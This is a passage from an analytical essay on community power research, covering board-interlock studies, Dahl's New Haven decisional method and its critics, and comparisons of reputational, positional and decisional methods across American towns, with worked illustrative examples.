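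Many of the small bankers and property owners were of Jewish or Italian descent. By Domhoff's account, Dahl objected in 1979 that Domhoff had excluded Jews and Italian-Americans from his study. Domhoff replied, correctly, that the clubs had excluded them, since they admitted no Jews and very few Italian-Americans. His business criteria were assets and directorships, not ancestry. But Dahl's objection does point to a limit on the result. The 56 per cent figure is evidence of a cohesive, mainly Protestant business establishment, but it is not evidence that nobody outside that establishment had economic resources to use in politics. The figure also leaves out the directors of the six or fifteen large companies outside the network.

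Domhoff also claims that the more central a man was in the business network, the more central he was in the social elite. Of the 91 local men with two or more seats, 80 per cent were in a club, which implies a figure of about 46 per cent for people with one seat. The figure was 76 per cent for men on three boards and 90 per cent for the 15 on four or more. These numbers support a difference between people with one seat and people with several, but not a steady rise in club membership as seats increase.

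### What people do with their seats

In 1958 Dahl criticised both Mills and Hunter for not examining specific cases. Someone who holds a post may not use its power, or may even be a figurehead, which is how Dahl saw the business leaders on New Haven's urban renewal committee. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, concedes that Mills in effect assumed the elite was powerful because it ran organisations with far greater resources than unions, parties or Congress.

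Mills's remark about the failure to act is one answer. A bank that refuses a loan can stop a building as effectively as a council that refuses permission. But if people in top posts are considered powerful whether or not they act, no record of decisions could count against the theory. A researcher can distinguish a bank that refused a loan from one that nobody asked only with evidence about what happened.

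Domhoff answers the objection that people in high positions may be figureheads by noting how many corporate leaders have served in the cabinet and other high offices. He thinks it unlikely that somebody behind the scenes was making their decisions. This argument is convincing for a Secretary of Defense, who gives orders, but less so for one of 25 directors at a bank.

He also answers more generally that every indicator of power has defects, so researchers should use several. In *C. Wright Mills, Floyd Hunter, and a Half-Century of Power Structure Research* (2007), he adds a fourth question to those of who is reputed to have power, who holds seats and who wins. The fourth is who benefits, meaning which group receives most of what people value, such as wealth and income. Pluralists object that a group may benefit by accident or because of events abroad, which is another reason not to rely on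 one indicator.

Combining indicators helps most when their errors are independent, and in New Haven they may not have been. Harold Grabino, who worked for the city's Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that the First New Haven National Bank was "at the top of the power structure". Asked why, he first suggested the bank's control of investment money, then withdrew that and said, "Just look at who's on its board of directors." Domhoff treats his own network finding as support for Grabino's claim, though not proof. But Grabino was inferring the bank's power from its board members, so its reputation and its position in the network rest partly on the same evidence.

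Researchers on interlocks later found a better test, which was to compare the behavior of companies that share directors with that of companies that do not. According to Chu and Davis, the sociologist Mark Mizruchi found that companies whose executives served on the same bank boards gave money to similar political candidates. Davis found that contentious practices in corporate governance spread quickly between boards through shared directors. Similarly, research on cities found that places with dense local business networks were better at lobbying their state legislature and supporting local charities, and that Atlanta's well-connected business elite won the Olympic Games for the city.

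In 1996, Mizruchi reviewed this work to ask what interlocks do, and *"What do interlocks do" revisited* (2020) examines 718 later publications on the subject. Chu and Davis cite his review to support the conclusion that directors' experience on one board shapes what they do on others. This is stronger evidence than a diagram of board seats because it concerns what directors do. It does not fully establish cause, since companies with similar politics may choose the same directors in the first place. Donations to the same candidates also do not show that the companies got what they wanted from government.

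### A thinner network

The American board network has changed greatly since Mills and Domhoff described it. Chu and Davis followed the boards of about 1,500 large public companies from 1997 to 2010. The average company was linked to 7.1 others in 2000 but only 5.0 in 2010. Seventeen people sat on six or more of these boards in 2000, and by 2010 nobody did. Among the 500 leading companies, the average shortest path between two connected companies lengthened from 3.2 steps to 4.2.

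Chu and Davis trace the change to how companies recruit directors. In 1997 a director who already had three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely to gain another within a year as a director with one. By 2009 such a director was 0.66 times as likely. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors and their advisers began to see people with many seats as overstretched, and some companies set limits. In a student thesis that extends the analysis past 2010, Singh (2023) reports that female and non-American directors have become better connected.

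Tom Mills and Domhoff (2023), in *The policy-planning capacity of the American corporate community*, reject the conclusion that American corporations lost much of their power when the links between their boards declined within ten years. They compare corporate networks in 1935–36 and 2010–11 and argue that, since at least the mid-1930s, corporations have worked out their general policies through a separate policy-planning process made up of foundations, think tanks and policy-discussion groups. In their view, the declining centrality of banks therefore does not affect this process.

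C. Wright Mills wrote that if directorships did not overlap, one should suspect that less formal channels of contact existed. He may have been right, but this means that a dense network counts as evidence of a united elite while a sparse one does not count against it. Anyone who takes this view has to show people using the other channels, which requires following particular policies from proposal to decision.

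## New Haven in the late 1950s: reconstructing who won each decision

A list of directors can show who is well placed to act together, but finding out whether they did so and got their way requires looking at particular cases. Dahl explained how to do this in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), three years before his New Haven book. He began with the popular belief that "they" run things, and complained that people can hold it in a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If the mayor and the council turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group also turns out to have little power, the believer can suggest another behind it, and so on without end.

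### A test that an elite could fail

Dahl proposed that researchers should accept the existence of a ruling elite only if they could establish three things:

1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions on which the group's preferences conflict with those of other likely groups.
3. In those decisions, the group's preferences regularly prevail.

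Under the first condition, the researcher must say who is in the elite and cannot claim that some other, hidden group is in charge whenever those people lose. The second excludes decisions on which everyone agreed. If the bankers and the voters both want a new bridge, its construction is not evidence that the bankers rule.

A group that lost a good share of the contested decisions would fail the test. That would refute only the claim about that group. Somebody could still propose another group, but they would have to define it and test it from the start. If the group's preferences never conflicted with anyone else's, the test would be inconclusive.

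"Regularly" is vague, especially when the sample is small. A group with an even chance of winning each decision will win at least four out of five about 19 per cent of the time, and at least eight out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. A researcher therefore needs quite a few contested decisions before a run of victories is strong evidence of power.

An elite might also avoid conflict by shaping what other people want. In a passage that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz quote in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Dahl admitted that much of a community might take on the elite's norms and goals, producing a "false consensus". He replied that nobody could confirm this either without examining concrete decisions. This is not a good answer, because the more complete the consensus, the fewer contested decisions there are to examine. The problem matters for New Haven because, as Stone and Whelan point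 out, Dahl thought all the major groups there shared a system of beliefs that confined conflict to narrow and shifting issues.

### Power as a change in probability

The test rests on a definition that Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, had published in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A bystander who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A police officer who makes them turn off a road they meant to follow does have power. Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

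M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does so if A does not. In Dahl's example, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for the increase on television, and a 0.1 chance if he does not. The appeal therefore raises the probability by 0.3. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, A has no power over B in that matter, however often B does what A wants.

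Dahl added two requirements that are useful in fieldwork. For A to have power over B, there must be some connection between them, and A must act before B responds. He imagined a company whose executives always comply immediately with the president, although the head of sales suggested every one of the president's policies to him beforehand. A researcher can discover this by learning who held which view and when, but not by learning only who announced the policies.

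Nobody can observe p₂, the probability that the city would have cleared a particular district without the mayor, because the city makes that decision only once. Dahl expected this kind of problem and warned that researchers would need working definitions to suit their own projects. He said these might differ from the formal definition in important ways, as his own did in New Haven.

### How Dahl kept score

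*Who Governs?* covers three issue areas: party nominations, public education and urban renewal. Under urban renewal, the city used federal money to clear and rebuild whole districts. Dahl and his assistants interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken an active part in decisions. They used these interviews and written records to work out who had proposed what, who had objected and what the city finally did. For renewal, they followed the decisions from 1950 to 1958. Raymond Wolfinger also observed the mayor, Richard Lee, and his chief aides directly.

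Dahl then counted successes. According to the rule that *Two Faces of Power* quotes from the book, people showed influence when they did any of the following:

- initiated an important policy over the opposition of others;
- vetoed a policy that others had initiated;
- initiated a policy that nobody opposed.

He regarded the people with the largest share of all the successes as the most influential:

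share of successes = (one person's successes) ÷ (all participants' successes)

The last item in the rule departs from the 1958 test, which accepted only decisions on which preferences conflicted. An official who puts forward ten welcome ideas scores ten, although this may reflect energy, or having the job of drafting proposals, more than an ability to overcome resistance. The tally is a good record of who initiated proposals, but it is weaker evidence of who would have prevailed against opposition.

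### Few leaders, and mostly different ones

Few people in any of the three areas had much direct influence, which Dahl defined as success in initiating or vetoing proposals. *Who Governs?* reports little overlap between the leaders and lesser leaders of the three areas, and those who could block proposals tended to be specialists. Dahl considered New Haven pluralist because mostly different people led each area, though he did not claim that everyone had an equal say. In renewal, Lee and his development administrator, Edward Logue, initiated most proposals. According to Domhoff's summary of Dahl's findings, the business community could often block proposals that directly threatened its economic interests but seldom initiated any.

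Party leaders kept firm control of nominations even after Connecticut passed a law in 1955 requiring parties to hold primary elections in some circumstances. Enrolment in New Haven's Democratic Party rose from 16,500 to 22,000 before the 1959 primaries, but fewer than half of the members voted, and an attempt by rivals to take over the party failed badly.

Dahl thought most citizens had a moderate amount of indirect influence, though hardly any had direct influence. Elected leaders considered their constituents' real or imagined wishes when deciding what to propose, and they treated some election results, such as those of 1945 and 1955, as approval for a line of policy. Wolfinger later defended the claim about indirect influence by saying he had personally observed Lee's constant concern with the next election.

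Dahl conceded that he could not measure indirect influence precisely, partly because leaders also shape the public preferences they respond to. He expected leaders to shape preferences more effectively when they were united, since citizens would then hear only one side. If leaders disagreed and competed for support, each could counter some of what the others told the public. How much influence voters had therefore depended on how leaders in different areas dealt with one another.

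### Five ways of fitting the leaders together

Dahl considered five possible patterns.

| Pattern | How leaders coordinate | Where Dahl found it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert control by economic notables | Wealthy private citizens settle policy in their clubs, homes and offices | Nowhere in modern New Haven |
| Executive-centred coalition | An elected leader holds together many allied groups, which need him more than he needs any of them | Under Mayor Lee |
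| Coalition of chieftains | Leaders from different areas bargain and exchange favours, with little hierarchy among them | Briefly, before Lee's coalition took shape |
| Independent sovereignties with spheres of influence | Different leaders control each area and leave one another alone | Before 1953 |
| Rival sovereignties | Leaders with incompatible aims fight it out through votes, courts or elections | Between the political parties |

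A city could therefore move from one pattern to another within a few years, or have two at once. Lee's coalition in particular depended on his skill and popularity. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book in *The New Leader*, stresses that even he was not a boss, because the terms of the coalition limited his power.

Dahl wrote that a tiny group of patricians ruled New Haven until about 1840. They had the most wealth, education and social standing, and openly held all the important public offices. Manufacturers later took over much of the wealth and many of the offices, and politicians from immigrant families then won elections because they were popular. Since the rich no longer held the top offices, anyone who thought they still ruled had to believe they did so behind the scenes.

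Dahl thought he had enough evidence to reject the idea of a secret elite. Researchers and journalists in other cities had apparently uncovered supposedly secret elites easily. In New Haven, several years of investigation had turned up no leads to one, and none of the fifty prominent citizens had hinted at a "secret cabal".

This is a strong argument against a conspiracy, but a business elite can hold power without conspiring. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people may dominate a city without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. Dahl's files contained hints of such dominance. Grabino, the redevelopment official, thought nothing could be done in town without the First New Haven National Bank. Dahl had good reason not to treat this opinion as proof, but he could have tested it against the decisions in which the bank had an interest.

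### A commission that never said no

The best-known dispute about the scoring concerns the Citizens Action Commission, which Mayor Lee created to support urban renewal. It had about 25 prominent members, many of them from business, and its committees included more than 400 people. The commission rarely opposed Lee, and Dahl concluded that it had little direct influence. Its main use was to make renewal look nonpartisan.

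Dahl also remarked that Lee was especially good at estimating what the commission would support or reject. Citing this remark, Bachrach and Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* that the commission's silence might mean that it was weak, or that it was so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would find "worth quarreling with"; the tally would be the same in both cases.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) takes the rule of anticipated reactions from the political scientist Carl Friedrich and applies it to a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Even if Congress passes every bill, this does not show that the president has power over it. By the same reasoning, Mayor Lee's many successes could partly reflect careful choice of what to propose.

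Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answers that the commission's failure to object was only one piece of the evidence Dahl presented on business and renewal. He adds that residents understood the relationship better than Dahl's critics did, since by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation for being under the mayor's control. This appeal to reputation is odd, given his earlier criticism of Hunter. Better evidence would be a proposal that Lee wanted but dropped after sounding out the commission's members, or one that he pushed through although he knew they disliked it.

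### Which decisions count as key decisions?

Everything in a decisional study depends on the choice of issues. A researcher who picks only those on which business leaders are divided or indifferent will find that they do not rule. In *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), Nelson Polsby offered four criteria for ranking issues by importance:

- how many people the outcome affects;
- how many kinds of community resources it distributes;
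- how large the amounts are;
- how drastically it changes the existing distribution.

The criteria at least require researchers to explain their choices, but Wolfinger acknowledged that Polsby set no threshold between important and unimportant issues. The criteria can also rank the same issues differently. For example, a small change in the tax rate affects everyone slightly, while clearing a slum changes a few thousand lives completely.

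Urban renewal clearly qualifies. By 1966 New Haven's programme amounted to $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 across all cities. At the end of 1963, 14 years after the federal programme began, 29 per cent of cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people still had no project under way.

The case for studying party nominations is less clear. They help choose the people who will make policy, but are not policy decisions themselves. A banker may not care which candidate a party selects if both would leave the bank alone. Dahl's choice is still defensible, because an elite that controlled the city would want some say over who became mayor. But if business leaders took no interest in nominations, that could mean either that they had no power over them or that they saw no need to use it.

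Bachrach and Baratz similarly objected that many of the economic notables lived in the suburbs and so had little reason to care about New Haven's public schools. If so, decisions about schools could not satisfy the second condition of Dahl's test. Wolfinger replied that about a third of the notables lived in the city, and that the rest had a stake in it because they controlled property there.

Wolfinger's reply is correct, but it helps his opponents. Property owners pay for schools through their taxes, and at a uniform rate the fifty largest owners would have paid nearly a third of any increase. Dahl himself wrote that the notables' main aim was to prevent tax increases. He thought their best weapons were the mayor and the Board of Finance, to which mayors appointed businessmen to win the confidence of business. Bachrach and Baratz noted that he discussed tax levels in general terms but did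 not examine the Board's decisions or their effects on the schools. The notables' wishes were most likely to conflict with those of parents and teachers over the school budget, so the budget would have been a better test than school policy in general.

Dahl's choice of issues also left out most of what concerned the city's Black residents. In *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, Peter Morriss observes that many of the major disputes of the early 1960s were about their treatment, including busing and the integration of housing estates. Serious riots followed later in the decade. Morriss also cites another critic's remark that none of the decision-makers in Dahl's study seems to have been Black. Dahl himself wrote, in a passage quoted in City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, an essay on the book by a local government ethics group, that people outside politics only rarely turn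 their demands into political issues. A sample of existing political issues will therefore include few of their demands.

### Why four victories may not be equal

Even with a fair sample of decisions, a researcher still has to decide how to add them up. Suppose that in Alderford, the invented town where Joan Pike and Helen Brandt disagreed about a bypass, the two win four decisions between them the following year. Pike persuades the council to extend the library's hours, hire a school crossing guard and rename a park, and nobody objects. Brandt gets it to rezone farmland for a shopping centre against fierce opposition.

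| Success | Credited to | Money involved | Chance of adoption with her effort (p₁) | Chance without it (p₂) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library hours | Pike | $10,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Crossing guard | Pike | $8,000 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Park name | Pike | $2,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rezoning | Brandt | $2,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

By a simple count, Pike has 75 per cent of the successes and Brandt has 25 per cent, so Pike is the most influential person in town. But the council would almost certainly have extended the library's hours without her, while Brandt turned a probable defeat into a victory. Brandt's success also involved 99 per cent of the money.

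Weighting each success by money would not solve the problem, since residents may care far more about the name of their park than its cost suggests. Adding up the values of M would not help either, because Pike would still lead by 0.75 to 0.60. Dahl had recognised the difficulty in *The Concept of Power*, where he compared his own power to get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon with the power of the police to stop about half of the drivers near his office from parking for too long. He thought there was no valid way to say who had more power, because power over different matters and different people cannot be measured on a single scale. Morriss points out that Dahl had allowed researchers to combine decisions only when they were comparable. Choosing a mayoral candidate and clearing a district do not seem to meet that requirement.

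Morriss also found the scoring categories unclear. Dahl did not define "veto". The word suggests that one person or a minority blocks a proposal, but the natural counterpart to initiating a policy is initiating successful opposition to it. One researcher might record Pike's campaign against the northern bypass as a veto, another might record it as a success for the southern route, and a third might credit the councillors who switched.

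Initiators also often depend on other people. Morriss gives the example of Sidney Silverman, the British MP whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for defeat until the government rearranged parliamentary business to save it. Silverman initiated the policy and won, so he would score a success, but he could not have got the bill through on his own.

Lee was in a similar position when he rebuilt downtown New Haven. In the mid-1960s the project looked likely to fail until he persuaded Macy's to open a department store there. One of his administrators admitted afterwards that without Macy's "it would have been just awful". The company could have ruined the project just by staying away, and Lee knew this while he was negotiating. But a tally of policies proposed and vetoed might record a success for Lee and nothing for Macy's.

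### Demands that never become decisions

Bachrach and Baratz's wider objection was that a researcher who starts with decisions has already missed part of how power is used. People can use a community's values, procedures and institutions to confine decision-making to "safe" issues, so that a demand that threatens them never comes to a vote. Keeping a demand off the agenda in this way is called a nondecision. The most successful nondecisions leave no trace in the record of any particular issue, because there is no proposal to defeat. Bachrach and Baratz also argued that the decisional method tends to produce pluralist findings, because if a researcher looks only at decisions and credits everyone who takes part with some power, power will appear widely spread almost anywhere.

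Wolfinger replied that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had managed to study nondecisions in the field. The necessary data were hard or impossible to collect, and a city fails to do so many things that a researcher needs a way to decide which ones reveal power. He also complained that the concept had grown to cover almost anything. In their book on Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted a business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, arguing that it helped to isolate militant Black groups. If both help and obstruction qualify, no behaviour could count against the theory. Wolfinger is right that the concept is loose, and his criticism resembles Dahl's complaint about elites that hide behind other elites. But suppressed demands aren't necessarily rare just because they are hard to observe. Wolfinger himself mentions that comparing a city with others may reveal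 what failed to happen there.

### What shows up in a record of decisions

A decisional study is most useful when people reputed to be powerful lose. In Seattle, the sociologist Delbert Miller used the reputational method to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Wolfinger points out that the most important issue during Miller's research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have weakened the unions. Most of the leading influentials favoured the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it was defeated. A list of reputations would not have revealed this. One lost vote cannot prove that business was weak in Seattle, but a defined group wanted something that others opposed and did not get it, which is the kind of case Dahl had asked for.

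The method can also identify people whom nobody thinks of as powerful, provided they act openly. Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman studied a rural community whose village board preferred to do nothing. Members of a local club sometimes built enough support for a measure to make the board give way, because the board feared that the club members would otherwise put up rival candidates. Anyone who followed such a measure from the start could identify the club's part in it and learn from the board members why they had given in.

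Power over things that stay the same is much harder to detect. If a mayor never proposes a tax increase because he expects the largest property owners to fight it, they get what they want every year without being credited with a single success. To find their influence, a researcher would have to know what the mayor would have proposed if he had not expected their opposition. That will not be in the minutes, though it might be in his private papers.

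## Syracuse and other places where several methods were used at once

Hunter found a business elite in Atlanta, and Dahl found changing coalitions in New Haven. Because they used different methods in different cities, the contrast could come from the cities or the methods. A researcher can begin to separate the two by applying several methods to one city at the same time. *Locating leaders in local communities* (1963), by Freeman, Fararo, Bloomberg and Morris Sunshine, takes this approach in Syracuse, New York, comparing four signs of leadership: reputation, formal position, participation in decisions and social activity.

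The best-known comparison is between the reputational and decisional methods. *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning* (Guseman and Hall, 1977), a report for the Texas highway department, collected such comparisons for 20 communities. Its Syracuse figures come from a book by Freeman that covered 39 decisions, more than any other study in the collection. Only 33 per cent of the reputed leaders in Syracuse were also leaders in decisions, and the same share of the leaders in decisions had a reputation for power.

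Because the researchers followed 39 decisions rather than two or three, it is hard to blame the poor match on an unlucky choice of issues. Anyone who had used only one of the methods in Syracuse would have missed two-thirds of the people the other identified.

Neither list necessarily shows who got their way. Guseman and Hall's proposed index of decisional leadership counts how many phases of a project a person took part in, from initiation and finding sponsors to recruitment and implementation, so Helen Brandt could score well on it despite losing over the Alderford bypass. In comparisons of this kind, a large overlap between the lists means that people with a reputation for power are also active, which is less than Dahl's test required.

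### How to calculate an overlap

There are two percentages for each community because the two lists may differ in length. If a reputational list has R names, a decisional list has D names, and s names are on both, then:

share of reputed leaders who are also decisional leaders = s ÷ R

share of decisional leaders who are also reputed leaders = s ÷ D

Suppose about 100 people in Alderford are active enough in public life to appear on either list. If the lists were unrelated, they would still share about R × D ÷ 100 names by chance. The table shows what might happen if a researcher ranked everyone by nominations and by activity, then cut off the same two rankings at different points.

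| Reputational list | Decisional list | Names on both | Share of reputational list | Share of decisional list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | Top 5 | 4 | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Top 5 | Top 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Top 20 | Top 20 | 9 | 45% | 45% | 4 |

The same people hold power in Alderford in every row, yet a researcher could report an overlap of anything from 20 to 80 per cent. In the first row, a critic of the reputational method could say that four-fifths of the reputed leaders did nothing, while a defender could say that the method found four of the five people who mattered. The critic's figure is unfair because a list of five names can cover at most a quarter of a list of 20, and the defender's is flattering because a long list includes more people by chance. Two lists of 20 share the most names, but only about twice as many as chance would produce, compared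 with eight times as many for the two lists of five.

The published percentages also show how the lists compared in length. In Oberlin, Ohio, 19 per cent of reputed leaders were decisional leaders, and 75 per cent of decisional leaders were reputed leaders. Dividing the second figure by the first gives R ÷ D, so the reputational list was about four times as long as the decisional list, and at most about 25 per cent of reputed leaders could have been decisional leaders. In Bennington, where the figures were 35 and 85 per cent, the reputational list was about two and a half times as long. The two Syracuse lists were equally long, so a difference in length cannot explain their low overlap.

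Researchers must choose how many mentions make someone a reputed influential, and the choice can make a large difference in a small place. In a 1971 research bulletin on two small Ohio communities, Given and Mitchell set the cut-off at four mentions. Six people in one community qualified, with 13, 10, 10, 8, 8 and 4 mentions. A cut-off of nine would have left three. Guseman and Hall instead propose calculating the average number of nominations among everyone with at least two, and treating those above it as the key leaders. This rule stops researchers from adjusting the cut-off to suit their theory, but there is no particular reason to think that power begins at the average.

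### Small towns in New York, and Dallas

In *Men at the Top* (1964), Robert Presthus compared two small New York towns, which he called Edgewood and Riverview, and followed five decisions in each. In Edgewood, 43 per cent of the reputed leaders were also decisional leaders, and in Riverview 64 per cent were. The lists within each town were equally long, so the same percentages of decisional leaders were also reputed leaders. Because the same researcher studied both towns, and they were similar in size and had lists of matching length, procedure is less likely to explain this difference than most differences between published studies. The difference may still amount to very few people. If each list had 14 names, for example, six people would have been on both lists in Edgewood and nine in Riverview.

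Presthus thought the two camps were closer than they believed. He suggested, in a remark quoted by Rice, that sociologists had found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists had found oligopoly and given it the more honourable name of pluralism. If five people run the schools and five people run urban renewal, both descriptions are partly right, but it still matters to a parent or a tenant whether they are the same five people.

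L. Vaughn Blankenship also studied two small communities in New York State and found "considerable overlap" between reputation and participation in decisions. He added that supporters of each method could accuse the other side of building its answer into its method.

Rice concludes from Blankenship's work that similar results prevail when researchers use two or more methods. Two small communities in one state are too little evidence for that conclusion, and the Syracuse findings contradict it. "Considerable" is also hard to compare with a percentage, since it could describe Riverview's 64 per cent and perhaps even Edgewood's 43.

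Carol Thometz's study of Dallas, published in 1963, is the clearest reported case of agreement in a large city. According to Domhoff, the reputational, positional and decisional methods all led her to the same conclusion. This agreement would be impressive because it included the positional method and because Dallas was much larger than the New York towns. However, all three methods might show that businessmen dominated a city even if each identified different businessmen. That would support a claim about a class or sector, but would leave open whether a small, connected group was in charge.

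### Why lists agree in some places

City size is an obvious possible explanation. In a small town people know one another, and informants can see who does the work. The finding by Preston and colleagues that two very different Texas towns had few concealed leaders fits this idea. But the figures that Guseman and Hall collected show no simple relation with size:

| Community | Population | Decisions studied | Reputed leaders who were also decisional leaders | Decisional leaders who were also reputed leaders |
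|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse | Over 100,000 | 39 | 33% | 33% |
| Petropolis | Over 100,000 | 18 | 85% | 100% |
| Metroville | Over 100,000 | 23 | 88% | 100% |
| Cibola | 10,000–24,999 | 2 | 100% | Close to 100% |
| Bennington | 10,000–24,999 | 3 | 35% | 85% |
| Oretown | 10,000–24,999 | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| Edgewood | 5,000–9,999 | 5 | 43% | 43% |
| Riverview | 5,000–9,999 | 5 | 64% | 64% |
| Oberlin | 5,000–9,999 | 12 | 19% | 75% |
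| Farmdale | Under 5,000 | 14 | 94% | 100% |

Overlaps are high in some large cities and low in some small towns, so size does not explain much of the difference. The number of decisions does not explain much either, since the match is nearly perfect both in Cibola, where it rests on two decisions, and in Metroville, where it rests on 23.

In Petropolis, Metroville, Oretown and Farmdale, every decisional leader was also a reputed leader. This match is suspicious because all four cases come from one book, *The Rulers and the Ruled* (1964), by Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson. It seems more likely that something in how the team drew up the lists helped produce the match than that they happened to choose four communities where active people were always well known. This raises the question of how far method determines findings across the published studies.

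Another explanation is that a single group dominates some places but not others. If the same few people own the main businesses, sit on the boards and settle most public questions, every method will identify them. Where different people lead on different issues, informants asked about general influence may name a few all-round figures, while the record of decisions mostly shows people who were active on a single issue. This explanation is plausible and would fit both Dallas and Syracuse, but it is circular if agreement between the lists is the only evidence for a dominant group. A researcher would need separate evidence, such as one family's share of the town's jobs or land, collected before comparing the lists.

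The kind of issue studied also affects which leaders a study finds. Guseman and Hall interviewed 70 residents and 20 activists in East Side, a Black neighbourhood in a large Texas city where people were contesting the widening of a freeway. A third of the reputed leaders were active on the freeway issue, and only a fifth of the activists were reputed leaders. The researchers found few general leaders, which they attributed to the neighbourhood's close ties with the wider city's decision-making structure. They also observed that established leaders who are content with a transport plan seldom campaign for it, while people who oppose one are vocal. A study of one controversial road will therefore tend to identify the road's opponents, few of whom may appear on a list of respected residents.

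Lists may also differ because they describe different years. A study of Black leadership in Providence, Rhode Island, found that only three of ten reputed leaders were still on the list a decade later. A researcher who asks today's informants about power and then reconstructs decisions from ten years ago could find little overlap between the two lists even if both methods were accurate.

### When two methods share a mistake

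Guseman and Hall advise highway planners that the three techniques normally agree substantially about who the top leaders are, and that one technique is usually enough. But in eight of the 18 communities for which they give a single figure for the overlap, fewer than half of the reputed leaders were also decisional leaders. Even when two methods agree, how much weight the agreement deserves depends on the errors each method is prone to.

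Suppose a city has 1,000 people who are active in public life, of whom 100 are powerful. A reputational study picks out 80 of the 100, but also 90 of the other 900, perhaps because they are rich or often in the newspapers. Someone on this list of 170 has a 47 per cent chance of being powerful. Now suppose a decisional study is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first study's. It will pick out 64 of the 80 powerful people on the reputational list, but only 9 of the 90 others on it. Someone on both lists then has an 88 per cent chance of being powerful.

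But if the decisional researcher makes exactly the same mistakes, the two lists will be identical, and a person on both will still have only a 47 per cent chance of being powerful. The researchers will have learned nothing from the second study, even though the overlap has risen to 100 per cent. Real cases fall between these extremes, so the researcher has to find out how the lists came about.

Mistakes can easily pass from one method to another. In the decisional procedure that Guseman and Hall recommend, researchers choose issues with the help of informants, public meetings and local newspapers. They then interview the main participants and follow up the names they give until no new ones appear. This is sensible fieldwork, but the resulting decisional list may depend on nominations. If the same editor tells one researcher who is powerful and another which decisions were important and who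 took part in them, the editor's blind spots may affect both the reputational and the decisional list. People who kept a demand off the agenda could also be missing from both, since there would be no decision to study and perhaps no publicity for informants to remember.

The reputational and positional methods can also produce the same errors, as Grabino's remark about the New Haven bank's directors suggested. Guseman and Hall report that reputed leaders usually hold visible posts, and conclude that the two methods largely agree. Given and Mitchell found that all six reputed influentials in the Ohio community held a senior post or a board seat in a bank, a business or the hospital, but the informants may have named them because they held those posts.

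Researchers can make agreement between methods more informative by applying each method independently. One team could collect nominations while another, without seeing the names, selects decisions from council records and works out what each participant wanted and what happened. The second team could also look for proposals that officials dropped. If both teams identified the same people, shared gossip would be a much less likely explanation.

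### When the methods measure different things

Two methods can both work and still have low overlap, because each may identify a different kind of person, as in Alderford. Penn State Extension's *Identifying Local Power Structures to Facilitate Community Development* advises community workers that positional methods tend to find heads of institutions, reputational methods find more general leaders, and studies of decisions find specialised activists.

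This defence has to have limits, or no disagreement would ever count against a method. If informants call a woman the most powerful person in town, but interviews with the mayor and council show that none of them has ever consulted her or considered her wishes, the informants are probably wrong about her present influence. If officials instead say that they always check with her before announcing a plan, the decisional researcher has missed her influence. Researchers can therefore learn the most by investigating people whom only one of the methods identifies.

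Researchers can also match their questions about reputation more closely to the decisions they study before comparing the results. Guseman and Hall suggest asking whose opposition would be impossible to overcome, or whose support would be essential, if someone wanted to get a highway built or improve the schools. If the answers then overlap more with the record of decisions on highways and schools, part of the original disagreement came from comparing general reputations with specific actions.

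Cibola shows that a researcher may find agreement or disagreement between methods depending on which two are compared. Its reputed leaders were almost exactly the people who led in the two decisions, but Schulze and Blumberg had found few of them on any list of people in leading positions.

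## Comparisons of many cities: whether the method determines the finding

In Syracuse, the choice of method changed who appeared on a list of leaders. In 1966 the sociologist John Walton used published studies to examine whether the choice of method could also change what researchers concluded about a whole city. According to Given and Mitchell, the first of his two articles, "Substance and Artifact", covered 33 studies of 55 communities. The title refers to whether a reported elite is a real feature of the town (substance) or a product of the researcher's procedure (artifact).

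Walton sorted the power structures that the studies described into four types:

- pyramidal, in which one cohesive group leads on most matters;
- factional, in which two or more lasting groups compete;
- coalitional, in which alliances form and change with the issue;
- amorphous, in which there is no lasting pattern of leadership.

He then cross-tabulated the types with the methods. Researchers who used the reputational method tended to report concentrated power, while those who used the decisional method tended to report dispersed power.

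His second article, "Discipline, Method, and Community Power", traced the difference to the researchers' training. Rice quotes Walton's conclusion that a researcher's discipline tends to determine the method, which in turn tends to determine "the image of the power structure". Sociologists mostly asked informants, while political scientists mostly reconstructed decisions. Rice also quotes Murray Stedman, who saw "a very high relationship" between methods and findings in this field.

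### From discipline to method to finding

Walton's claim has two links, and both have to be fairly strong for a researcher's discipline to make much difference to the result. Suppose 80 per cent of sociologists and 20 per cent of political scientists use the reputational method. Suppose also that 70 per cent of reputational studies find concentrated power, compared with 30 per cent of decisional studies. If discipline matters only through the choice of method, then:

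sociologists who find concentrated power = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 62 per cent

political scientists who find it = (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 38 per cent

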